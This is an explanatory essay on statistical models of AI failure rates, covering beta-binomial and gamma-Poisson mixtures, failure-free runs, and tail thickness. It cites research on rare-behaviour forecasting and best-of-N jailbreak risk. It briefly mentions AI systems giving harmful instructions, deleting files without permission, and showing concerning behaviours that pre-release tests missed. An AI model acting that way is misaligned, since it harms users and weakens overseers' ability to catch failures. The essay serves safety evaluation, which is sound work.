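# Hierarchical uncertainty about failure rates and the tail risk of deployed AI systems

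## Failure rates, test samples and the different meanings of "tail"

A deployed AI system, such as a chat model or a coding agent, will occasionally fail in a serious way. It might give a user working instructions for a poison, or delete files it had no permission to touch. Before release, developers estimate how often this will happen by running the system on a sample of inputs and counting the failures, but the sample is usually too small to determine the rate precisely. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that accounts for this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate and averaging its predictions over all of them. A simpler model would use one best estimate as if it were the true rate. Compared with using a single estimate, averaging can make a disaster look more likely, less likely or equally likely, depending on which disaster is meant and how many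 uses of the system share the same unknown rate.

A test sample can be too small to reveal a serious failure that is almost certain to occur after release. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries and then releases it to users who send a million, and a particular serious failure occurs on average once in 100,000 queries. The test has about a 99% chance of showing no such failures. The million user queries will produce about ten, and the chance that they produce none is about 1 in 22,000. A model that failed ten times as often would still have about a 90% chance of passing the same test, and would then fail about 100 times in use.

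Real gaps tend to be wider than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a chat model that complies with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would most likely include none of those prompts, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a 24-hour round of tests on an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview had missed the most concerning behaviours, which it discovered only in later monitored use inside the company. In its monitoring, some kinds of misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of completions,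 or two in a million.

### What a failure rate depends on

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes its basic terms from traditional software engineering. A failure occurs when the system, used under stated conditions, does not do what its users require. The failure rate is the probability that one use produces a specified failure, and the exposure is the number of uses the prediction covers. A "use" can be a single response, a conversation or a whole task, and the failure rate depends on which is chosen. If responses fail independently at a rate of one in 100,000, about one in 5,000 conversations of twenty responses will contain a failure.

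The rate also depends on what people ask. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in actual use. Write P(x) for the share of use that consists of input x, and p(x) for the probability that x produces the failure when the model's answer is sampled, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability of x. Then

failure rate = Σ P(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

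In traditional deterministic software, p(x) is either 0 or 1, and the sum adds up how often users enter inputs that cause failures, so the number of bugs is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

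Language models are just as sensitive to the profile. Zhao cites two reading-comprehension test sets on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If 90% of a customer's questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, the model gets about 13% of them wrong. If the proportions are reversed, the same model gets about 41% wrong. Likewise, a failure count from prompts that testers chose for their difficulty gives a rate under the testers' profile, which needs correcting before it applies to any other profile.

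Then there is the scoring. Someone or something has to decide whether each output was a failure, and for large samples that is usually another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out the effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

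TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

For rare failures, the second term is the larger one. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, which is good by most standards. The judge will flag about a hundred outputs in every 100,000, and about one of those will be a real failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report rates for OpenAI's models from around one to a few dozen per 100,000 turns, and they describe these rates as the outputs of fixed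 grading procedures that may be imperfect. A rate such as "one in 100,000" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the profile and the judge.

### One coin or a bag of coins

Even when the failure rate is known exactly, the number of failures is uncertain. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a million independent uses will produce ten failures on average, and usually between 4 and 17. Testing can't narrow that range, because it comes from chance in the use itself. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. Testing does reduce uncertainty about the rate, which they call epistemic.

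We need to distinguish between kinds of ignorance, and a bag of eleven coins can illustrate why. Heads stands for failure. Ten of the coins land heads once in a million tosses, and the eleventh, a bad coin, lands heads once in 10,000. The average failure rate across the bag is exactly 1 in 100,000.

Someone draws one coin, cannot tell which kind it is, and tosses it a million times. This is shared-rate uncertainty, because every toss depends on the same unknown rate and a wrong guess about that rate is wrong for all million tosses. Before the first toss, the odds are ten to one that the coin is a good one. This distribution over the possible rates is the prior. Suppose the first thousand tosses all come up tails, meaning no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which treats a system that passes every test, gives the probability of n independent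 tests without failure as (1 − x)ⁿ for a failure rate of x. That probability is 0.999 for a good coin and 0.905 for the bad one, so the tails are very weak evidence that the coin is good. They lower the chance that it is bad from 9.1% to 8.3%. The updated distribution is the posterior.

Averaging over both kinds of coin with the posterior weights gives the predictive distribution for the next million tosses. It has two humps, one near one head, from the 92% chance of a good coin, and one near a hundred heads, from the 8% chance of the bad coin. The mean is a little over nine heads, a count that almost never occurs. The count varies more than it would with a single known rate, which statisticians call overdispersion. The weights on the coins are a mixing distribution. The standard beta-binomial and gamma-Poisson models do the same averaging with a continuous distribution of rates instead of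 two kinds of coin.

If someone instead draws a new coin from the bag for every toss and puts it back afterwards, each toss has a 1 in 100,000 chance of heads, independently of the others, even though the coins differ as much as before. The number of heads in a million tosses then has exactly the same distribution as it would with a single coin known to have that chance of heads. This is per-query variation, meaning real differences in failure rate between inputs, with a new input each time.

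AI deployments contain both. A developer may not know whether training left a model with some bad tendency, and if it did, every conversation runs on the same weights, as with the single coin. Prompts are more like the bag, because some are far more dangerous than others and users keep sending new ones. Some cases fall in between, since, as Zhao notes, requests can share a user, an incident, a cache or a set of retrieved documents. These links also matter in testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that treating test results as independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high failure rate can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing.

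Per-query variation starts to matter when someone submits the same prompt repeatedly, as an attacker does. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, drawing 49 answers per prompt from each. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where sampling is most random, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the success probability of many prompts but raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it, and 49 attempts are enough to make success likely even when the probability per attempt is small.

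### Five tails

People who worry about "the tail" of a system's failures can mean at least five things.

The simplest measure of tail risk is the chance of at least one failure, which is most relevant when a single failure would be catastrophic. For a known failure rate p and exposure n, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Jones and colleagues let p vary from query to query and call the result the aggregate risk.

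A company that can absorb ten incidents but not a hundred cares more about the chance of very many failures.

Others ask how long the system will run without failing. *HIP-LLM* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that a given number of future tasks, drawn independently from the operational profile, all succeed. For any fixed number of tasks, this is one minus the probability of at least one failure. But the distribution of run lengths has its own tail, and a long one is desirable because it means long runs without failure are more likely.

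The fourth meaning is the upper end of the distribution over rates, or how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Zhao gives an invented rule that accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of severe failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. When the rates belong to different queries, however, the upper end means the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues use "worst-query risk" for the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A few prompts can have very high failure rates even when the model's average rate is well known.

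Finally, even if we knew the failure rate exactly, we would not know how much harm each failure does. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, while a system that fails constantly can be safe if the failures are harmless.

The coin example shows how much these can differ. The average rate is 1 in 100,000 in both columns below. In the second column, all uses share one rate, drawn from the bag, before any testing.

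| Quantity | Rate known | One shared rate, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in a million uses | 99.995% | 67% |
| At least 50 failures in a million uses | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ | 9% |
| No failure in three million uses | about 1 in 10¹³ | 4.5% |
| 95th percentile of the rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm done by one failure | not determined by the rate | not determined by the rate |

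Here, uncertainty makes a large number of failures far more likely but makes at least one failure less likely. Whether it "fattens the tail" therefore depends on which of these outcomes "tail" refers to. The result also depends on keeping the average rate the same. If the second column had started from a rate of 1 in 100,000 and added some chance of a worse one, the chance of at least one failure would have risen too.

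Whether a tail is "fat" depends on how quickly the probability of exceeding x shrinks as x grows. In an exponential tail, that probability shrinks by the same factor each time x grows by a fixed amount. The length of a failure-free run has an exponential tail when the failure rate is known. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, every further 100,000 uses multiply the chance that the run is still going by about 0.37. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next use given no failure so far, stays constant. In a power-law tail, the probability shrinks by the same factor each time x is multiplied by a fixed amount, so it falls like x to a fixed negative power. If an exponential tail and a power-law tail with power −2 both have a 1% chance of exceeding 10, the chance of exceeding 100 is 1 in 10²⁰ for the exponential tail and 1 in 10,000 for the power-law tail.

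A handful of observations near 10 is not enough to tell the two apart, and a wrong guess has serious consequences. Schwarzer and Niekum analyse forecasts that assume an exponential tail and extend it from the riskiest test inputs to the riskiest inputs in deployment. Such a forecast is too low if the true tail is heavier than exponential, and too high if it is lighter. They also describe how a forecast can fail when deployment contains a kind of dangerous input too rare to appear in the test, because the fitted tail then describes only the other inputs.

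Averaging over an unknown scale, as in a scale mixture of normal distributions, can turn a thin tail into a power law, but some of the five quantities are bounded and so cannot have a power-law tail. The number of failures cannot exceed the exposure, and a rate cannot exceed one. The length of a failure-free run has no upper limit, and any upper limit on the size of a harm would not show up in a test of the system.

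## How uncertainty about a rate changes the predicted number of failures

The bag in the coin example held only two kinds of coin. Someone unsure of a failure rate usually considers a range of values, so statisticians replace the bag with a smooth probability distribution over all the possible rates. Two standard models that do this are the beta-binomial and the gamma-Poisson. The beta-binomial is exact for a fixed number of uses that each either fail or don't. The gamma-Poisson is a close approximation when failures are rare, and its formulas are easier to read.

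### The beta-binomial model

For a known failure rate p, the chance that n independent uses produce exactly k failures is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n uses fail. Now let p be uncertain, and describe its possible values with a beta distribution, whose density is

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b).

The positive numbers a and b set the shape of the curve, and dividing by B(a, b) makes the area under it equal to one. The mean rate is μ = a/(a + b). When a and b are both large, the curve is a narrow hump around μ. When a is well below one and b is large, most of the probability lies very close to zero, and a small remainder is spread over much higher rates.

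To get the predictive distribution, multiply the two expressions and integrate over p. Both contain only powers of p and of 1 − p, so the powers add up and the integral has the same form as the one that defines B. The result is

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b).

The ease of this step is the main reason for using a beta curve. Nothing about AI systems in particular recommends it.

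The expected number of failures is nμ, exactly as it would be with a known rate of μ. The spread is different. To find it, look at two uses that share the unknown rate. Given p, both fail with probability p². Averaged over p, that is the mean of p², which exceeds μ² by the variance of p. The two results are therefore correlated, even though neither use affects the other. Dividing by the variance of a single result, μ(1 − μ), gives the correlation:

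ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)],

which for a beta distribution equals 1/(a + b + 1). Adding up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances gives

variance of the number of failures = n · μ(1 − μ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Only the value 1/(a + b + 1) depends on the beta curve, so the formula also works for the bag of coins, where ρ is about 0.00008. The correlation arises because a failure is evidence that the coin is bad, which makes further failures more likely.

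This small correlation raises the variance by only 8% in a test of 1,000 uses, but in a million uses it makes the variance 82 times as large and raises the standard deviation from about 3 failures to about 29. The effect grows because the number of pairs increases much faster than the number of uses. When the rate is known, the standard deviation keeps shrinking relative to the mean as use increases, but when all uses share one unknown rate, it shrinks only to a limit. For the coins, that limit is about 2.8 times the mean, however many tosses there are.

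### The gamma-Poisson model

When failures are rare and uses are many, the binomial distribution is almost the same as a Poisson distribution, in which

P(k failures | p) = e^(−np) · (np)ᵏ / k!.

The matching curve for the unknown rate is the gamma distribution, with density

β^α · p^(α − 1) · e^(−βp) / Γ(α),

where Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The mean rate is α/β. The shape α controls how uneven the possibilities are, with small values putting most of the probability near zero. The other parameter, β, has the units of a number of uses.

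Multiplying the two expressions leaves p^(α + k − 1) · e^(−(β + n)p), along with factors that don't involve p. This is another gamma curve, whose integral is Γ(α + k)/(β + n)^(α + k), so

P(k failures) = [Γ(α + k) / (k! · Γ(α))] · (β/(β + n))^α · (n/(β + n))ᵏ.

Statisticians call this the negative binomial distribution. If m = nα/β is the expected number of failures, the variance is m + m²/α. The first term is the chance variation that would remain if the rate were known, and the second comes from uncertainty about the rate. The gamma curve gives some probability to failure rates above one, which are impossible, but with a mean near 1 in 100,000 that probability is usually too small to matter.

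The model comes from research on factory accidents. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether some workers were more liable to accidents than others, or whether a few had just been unlucky. One of their data sets covers 648 women who worked on six-inch high-explosive shells for five weeks.

| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Predicted if all had the same rate | Predicted with gamma-distributed rates |
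|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The model with a single rate predicts too few women without an accident and far too few with three or more. The gamma model has only one extra parameter and fits both ends of the distribution much better. Its fitted shape parameter is a little under one.

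Greenwood and Yule first tried a normal distribution of rates but rejected it because a rate can't be negative and the true distribution was probably skewed. They acknowledged that they then chose the gamma for convenience and that no objective evidence favoured one skewed curve over another. The table can't provide such evidence, at least for the far tail, because only five women had more than three accidents.

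They also considered a rival explanation, in which everyone starts with the same chance of an accident, but having one changes a person's chance of having another. If each accident raises that chance by a fixed amount, the counts again follow a negative binomial distribution. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that rates differed from the start. Similarly, extra spread in the incident counts of AI deployments could mean that some deployments are more prone to incidents than others, or that one incident taught people how to cause the next.

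A newly released model differs from the shell factory because the developer has only one failure rate to learn from. Greenwood and Yule had data on hundreds of women, so differences between the women's rates showed up in the data. With only one model, the mixing distribution mostly describes the developer's beliefs, and no number of failures from that model can show whether the distribution had the right shape.

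### Why one failure becomes less likely and many become more likely

For a given rate p, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. As p rises this chance falls steeply at first and then levels off, so its graph bends upwards. Jensen's inequality, a basic result about curved functions, states that on such a graph the average of the heights is at least the height at the average point. Hence

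average of (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ (1 − μ)ⁿ.

If the mean rate stays the same, spreading out the possible rates can only raise the chance of no failures and therefore lower the chance of at least one.

Suppose a system has a known failure rate, and one failure is expected over its deployment. The chance of no failures is 37%. Now suppose the system is equally likely to be flawless or to have twice that rate. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of no failures rises to 57%, the average of 100% for a flawless system and 14% for one with the doubled rate. It rises because a flawless system never fails, while many of the extra failures at the doubled rate occur in deployments that would have had a failure anyway.

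Uncertainty about the rate raises the chance of a large number of failures, by the same inequality. The chance of ten or more failures is almost zero when one is expected, and it climbs faster and faster as the rate rises, until about nine are expected. Spreading the rate over values below that point therefore raises the average chance of ten or more. If the spread extends above that point, where the graph levels off, Jensen's inequality alone doesn't settle whether the average chance rises or falls.

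*Stochastic Ordering of Exponential Family Distributions and Their Mixtures* (2009) gives a more general argument. It compares the probability of each count under the mixture with its probability under a single known rate. The logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second is a convex function of the count, whatever the mixing distribution, so it can cross zero at most twice. If the two distributions have the same mean, it must cross exactly twice. The mixture then gives more probability to the lowest and highest counts and less to those in the middle, as in Greenwood and Yule's table.

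We can see the size of the effect by holding the expected number of failures at one and giving the rate gamma distributions with decreasing shape parameters.

| What is known about the rate | No failures | 10 or more | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 37% | about 1 in 9 million | less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 50% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Gamma, shape 0.1 | 79% | 2.8% | about 1 in a million |
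| Gamma, shape 0.01 | 95% | 1.9% | about 0.2% |

Compared with the known rate, a mixture with a shape of 0.1 lowers the chance of at least one failure from 63% to 21%, but raises the chance of ten or more about 250,000 times. The most likely explanation for ten failures is a high rate, since there is a 2.4% chance that the rate is more than ten times its mean. The mixture makes zero failures more likely, one, two or three less likely, and every count from four upwards more likely.

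Increasing the spread of the failure rate eventually lowers some tail probabilities. As the shape parameter falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of ten or more failures goes down while the chance of a hundred or more goes up enormously, because high rates become rarer but more extreme. With one failure expected, the chance of ten or more can't exceed 10% under any mixing distribution, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected number above one.

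As with the coins, this result holds only if the mean rate stays fixed, and it's easy to break that condition without noticing. For a gamma distribution with shape 0.1, the median rate is about 1/170 of the mean. Someone who used the median as a best estimate would predict 0.006 failures and a 0.6% chance of at least one. Averaging over the full distribution raises that chance to 21%. Accounting for uncertainty therefore raises the predicted chance of failure when the starting estimate is the median, although it lowers that chance when the starting estimate is the mean.

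### Which uses share a rate

So far, every use has shared one unknown rate. If each use instead draws its own rate independently, as when every user sends a fresh prompt, the number of failures is exactly binomial with the average rate μ, as it was when every toss used a new coin. In the example with one expected failure, the chance of no failures returns to 37% and the chance of ten or more to about 1 in 9 million, no matter how much the failure rate varies between prompts.

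For a stream of new prompts, the relevant uncertainty is about the average failure rate over the operational profile, which could be small even when the rates for individual prompts differ by a factor of a million. A developer might mistakenly put the measured spread between prompts into the beta-binomial formula to predict total failures, which would make the predicted range far too wide.

A fixed list of prompts is slightly different again. If a benchmark runs each of n prompts once, and prompt i fails with known probability pᵢ, the variance of the total is

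n · μ(1 − μ) − Σ(pᵢ − μ)²,

which is less than the binomial variance. The chance of at least one failure also goes up compared with giving every prompt the average rate. In the extreme case, one prompt always fails and the others never do, so there is exactly one failure every time and the chance of at least one is 100% instead of 63%. For rare failures the difference is negligible unless a few prompts fail nearly every time. Still, it's a case where variation makes the predicted spread narrower.

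Someone may also send one query over and over. Its failure rate is then common to all the attempts, and the shared-rate mathematics returns, this time with a mixing distribution that describes real differences between queries. Under a beta distribution of those rates, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the exact chance that a randomly chosen query produces no failure in N attempts:

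Γ(a + b) · Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b) · Γ(a + b + N)].

For large N, this falls in proportion to N^(−a), a power law, and they use it to predict how often repeated jailbreak attempts succeed. The formula averages over queries, but for an attacker who already knows which query is weakest, only that query's own rate matters.

Most deployments fall somewhere in between. Suppose uses come in groups of g, such as the turns of one conversation, with one rate per group and independent draws for different groups. The variance is then larger than the binomial variance by a factor of

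1 + (g − 1)ρ,

where g has replaced the total exposure n. With the correlation from the coin example, conversations of twenty turns increase the variance by about 0.15%, while a rate shared by a million uses makes it 82 times as large. A very large deployment can therefore have a predictable failure count if its groups are small and the average rate is well known. A flaw in the model's weights puts every use in the same group.

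### How long a system runs before it fails

The gamma-Poisson model also gives the distribution of failure-free runs. For a known small rate p, the chance of reaching t uses without a failure is very nearly e^(−pt). Averaging over the gamma curve gives

S(t) = ∫ e^(−pt) · β^α · p^(α − 1) · e^(−βp) / Γ(α) dp = (β/(β + t))^α = (1 + t/β)^(−α).

This is the same as the probability of zero failures in the count formula, with t in place of n. Take a mean rate of 1 in 100,000 with a shape of 0.1, which makes β equal to 10,000. The chance of three million uses without a failure is about 57%, compared with about 1 in 10¹³ if the rate is known to be 1 in 100,000. The chance of a billion uses without a failure is still 32%. For any shape of one or less, the expected length of the failure-free run is infinite, even with a mean rate of 1 in 100,000.

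Dividing the speed at which S(t) falls by S(t) itself gives the hazard rate:

h(t) = α/(β + t).

The hazard starts at the mean rate, α/β, and falls to half that by t = β. In the example, it falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1.1 million after 100,000 uses without a failure. Each system in the mixture has a constant rate, but those with high rates tend to fail early, so a system that is still running probably has a low rate. For a single model with an unknown rate, the falling hazard reflects what an observer learns from a clean record, just as a run of tails makes it less likely that a coin is biased towards heads.

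Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000) describes this effect in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. When Proschan pooled the times between failures, the failure rate seemed to decline over time. Each airplane's times followed an exponential distribution, with a constant failure rate that differed from airplane to airplane, so the decline came from pooling them. Pooled incident records from many AI deployments could show the same pattern without any of the deployments getting safer.

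Mixing items with different failure rates can even hide the fact that each one is wearing out. Finkelstein and Esaulova (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates*, cite an experiment on a varied batch of miniature light bulbs, in which the failure rate rose for a while and then declined. A model in which every bulb wears out, but some much faster than others, explains this. The weak bulbs burn out first, and for a time their loss lowers the batch's failure rate faster than the ageing of the others raises it.

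### Why the run has a power-law tail and the count does not

For large t, S(t) is proportional to t^(−α), a power law, although every curve in the average is exponential. The negative binomial count comes from the same gamma distribution but has an exponential tail, because its tail depends on the gamma density at high rates, while the tail of S(t) depends on the density near zero.

A system with a failure rate much above 1/t will almost certainly have failed by time t, so S(t) depends mainly on the probability that the rate is below about 1/t. When t is large, this probability is proportional to t^(−α), because the gamma density near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1). With a shape of α = 0.1, making a long failure-free run ten times longer reduces its probability by only about a fifth.

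A very large number of failures requires a very high rate. At high rates, the factor e^(−βp) makes the gamma density fall exponentially, so the probability of k failures also falls roughly exponentially when k is large. Each additional failure then multiplies the probability by roughly n/(β + n), which is 0.91 in the worked example. In a Poisson distribution with one expected failure, the corresponding factor is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The negative binomial tail is therefore much fatter than the Poisson tail but far thinner than a power-law tail.

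Neither result requires a gamma distribution. Finkelstein and Esaulova prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the hazard at late times depends only on the mixing distribution near its lower end. If the density of the rate p behaves like p^(α − 1) near zero, the hazard of a mixture of exponentials approaches α/t. If the lowest possible rate is positive, the hazard settles at that rate and the tail of the run becomes exponential again. With the two kinds of coin, the hazard falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 and stays there. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for repeated attempts at a set of tasks, where the share still unsolved follows a power law only if the success rates have a power-law density near zero.

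So the optimistic chance of a billion uses without a failure comes almost entirely from an assumption about rates near zero. A test of 1,000 uses can't check that assumption, because rates of one in a billion and one in a trillion would both almost certainly produce no failures. A developer who thinks some low rate of failure is unavoidable should use a curve with a floor at that rate, which gives very long failure-free runs a much lower predicted probability.

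*Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (Valiquette, Toulemonde and colleagues, 2023) shows how the upper tail of the failure rate's distribution determines the upper tail of the number of failures. If the rate has a power-law tail, the count has a power-law tail with the same exponent. If the rate has an exponential tail, as the gamma distribution does, the chance of exceeding a count eventually shrinks by a constant factor with each further failure. If the rate has a finite upper limit, the count's tail eventually falls faster than any exponential, much like that of an ordinary Poisson distribution.

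The power-law case arises in insurance against storm damage. *About the Justification of Experience Rating* (2010) suggests modelling the number of claims as Poisson, with a rate that represents the storm's severity and follows an inverse-gamma distribution, which has a power-law upper tail. One storm hits many insured houses at once, so the severity is a shared rate. The paper's numerical calculations indicate that the number of claims has a fat tail, and the theorem of Valiquette and colleagues implies the same.

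The exposure still limits how many failures an AI system can have, but that limit may be too high to be reassuring. With ten failures expected in a million uses, the count could follow something close to a power law over several orders of magnitude before the limit mattered. Assuming a gamma curve for the failure rate rules this out, but only if the curve's parameters are known. *Assessing Risk Heterogeneity through Heavy-Tailed Frequency and Severity Mixtures* (2025) studies the case where the negative binomial's own probability parameter, here n/(β + n), is also uncertain. The resulting count has a power-law tail exactly when the density of that parameter follows a power law as the parameter approaches one. Here, that happens as β approaches zero and the mean failure rate grows without limit.

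## Whether uncertainty about uncertainty produces power-law tails

In the last example, doubt about the parameters of a gamma distribution turned an exponential tail into a power law. Some writers on risk argue that this happens almost everywhere. Every estimate has a margin of error, which is itself an estimate with its own margin of error. Adding enough of these layers, they argue, gives even a normal distribution a power-law tail. The argument comes from finance and the economics of climate change, where it concerns losses and temperatures, and it applies only in part to failure rates.

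### A normal distribution with an unknown spread

Suppose a loss X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that X exceeds 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Its average is still 1, but the chance that X exceeds 5 rises to about 1 in 4,700, which is 750 times higher. Nearly all of that chance comes from the larger standard deviation. Lowering the standard deviation can reduce the original chance by at most 1 in 3.5 million, which is too little to offset the increase.

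The chance that X exceeds 1 falls slightly, from 15.9% to 13.8%. Jensen's inequality explains both changes. The chance of exceeding a threshold is a convex function of the standard deviation if the threshold is more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and concave if it is above the mean but closer. A little uncertainty about the standard deviation therefore makes X more likely to exceed distant thresholds and less likely to exceed moderate ones.

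Some of the 750-fold increase comes from extra variance, since the average of 0.5² and 1.5² is 1.25 rather than 1. If the standard deviations are instead 0.5 and 1.32, which keeps the variance at 1, the chance of exceeding 5 rises about 140-fold.

This mixture still doesn't have a power-law tail. Far enough out, its density is close to half that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. No mixture of normal distributions has a power-law tail if the possible standard deviations have an upper limit. A power law requires arbitrarily large standard deviations, with probabilities that fall slowly enough.

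The standard example uses the precision λ, which is one divided by the variance, and gives it a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Averaging the normal density over λ gives

f(x) = ∫ √(λ/2π) · e^(−λx²/2) · β^α · λ^(α − 1) · e^(−βλ) / Γ(α) dλ.

The terms in λ combine into λ^(α − ½) · e^(−λ(β + x²/2)), which is another gamma curve, so

f(x) = [Γ(α + ½) / (Γ(α) · √(2πβ))] · (1 + x²/(2β))^(−α − ½).

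This is Student's t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, rescaled by √(β/α). For large x, the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−2α). The algebra is the same as for the failure-free run, with x²/2 in place of the time t. The result has the same weakness, because the exponent depends entirely on the gamma density near λ = 0, which describes how likely very large standard deviations are.

More data makes this tail thinner but never makes it normal. Suppose ten observations have a typical size of 1, and we know the mean but not the standard deviation. With a common default prior, the next observation follows a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and its chance of exceeding 5 is about 940 times the normal value. After a hundred observations, it is only four times the normal value. The chance of exceeding 10 is still 6.5 million times the normal value after a hundred observations,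 although that is only 5 in 10¹⁷.

By contrast, if the standard deviation is known and the mean follows a normal distribution, X is still normal but has a larger variance.

### Errors on error rates

*The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012) begins with an event whose estimated probability is zero. Because a probability can't be negative, any error in that estimate means the true probability is higher, so the average over the possible errors must be above zero. Taleb then applies the same doubt to the size of the error, to the error in that size, and so on. In his view, anyone who stops at some level should declare the stopping point as an assumption made in advance.

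Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, turn the regress into a model. They start with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is σ. The first layer of doubt multiplies σ by either 1 + ε or 1 − ε, with equal probability. The second layer multiplies the result by one of the same two factors, and so on for n layers. The average standard deviation remains σ throughout, while the variance of X becomes

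σ² · (1 + ε²)ⁿ.

The layers affect the probability of extreme values much more than they affect the variance. With σ equal to 1, Taleb calculates how many times more likely X is to exceed a threshold with the layers than without them.

| Layers of doubt | X above 3 | X above 5 | X above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 1% | 1.02 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 25 layers of 1% | 1.09 | 1.9 | 3,300 |
| 5 layers of 10% | 2.7 | 146 | 10¹² |
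| 25 layers of 10% | 8.6 | 5,300 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The last ratio is so large mainly because the normal distribution gives almost no probability to values above 10. With 25 layers of 10%, the chance of such a value is about 1 in 36,000.

Taleb and Cirillo write that the tails tend towards power-law behaviour as the number of layers grows. The curve gets straighter on a logarithmic plot, but it never becomes a power law. With 25 layers of 10% uncertainty, the standard deviation can't be more than about 11 times its starting value, so the tail eventually falls as fast as a normal one. Adding layers forever doesn't produce a power law either. The average standard deviation stays the same, but the median shrinks by half a percent with each layer. After thousands of layers, nearly all the probability is on tiny standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding any fixed threshold falls towards zero.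 The variance keeps growing only because of increasingly rare and extreme values.

For a large but finite number of layers, the standard deviation is a product of many factors, so its logarithm is a sum of many small independent terms. Such sums tend to be normal, which makes the standard deviation approximately lognormal. A normal distribution averaged over a lognormal standard deviation has a tail heavier than an exponential but lighter than any power law.

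The power law comes from the next step, which is an approximation. The lognormal average has no simple formula, so Taleb and Cirillo replace the lognormal distribution of the precision with a gamma distribution that has the same relative spread. The result is a Student's t distribution, with about seven degrees of freedom if the variances of the errors add up to 0.25, as with 25 layers of 10%. Extreme values of X come from precision near zero, where the lognormal density vanishes faster than any power of λ and the gamma density doesn't. The substitution therefore makes the far tail of X heavier and creates the power law. Taleb and Cirillo describe the gamma as a cautious lower bound because the lognormal has a heavier upper tail, but that upper tail is high precision, which produces small values of X.

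By their own definition, under which any tail thicker than a normal one counts as fat, their conclusion holds without this step.

They also consider errors that shrink from layer to layer. If the first error is 20% and each later one is 0.9 times the one before, the variance rises by only 23%, even with infinitely many layers. The average fourth power of X, which is more sensitive to extreme values, roughly triples. The standard deviation can never exceed 6.7 times its starting value, so the tail is eventually normal. Taleb thinks shrinking errors are realistic for sampling from a well-understood population, but that forecasters should assume errors that don't shrink. Mathematics can't settle which assumption is right, because that depends on how well people know the size of their own mistakes.

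### Weitzman's dismal theorem

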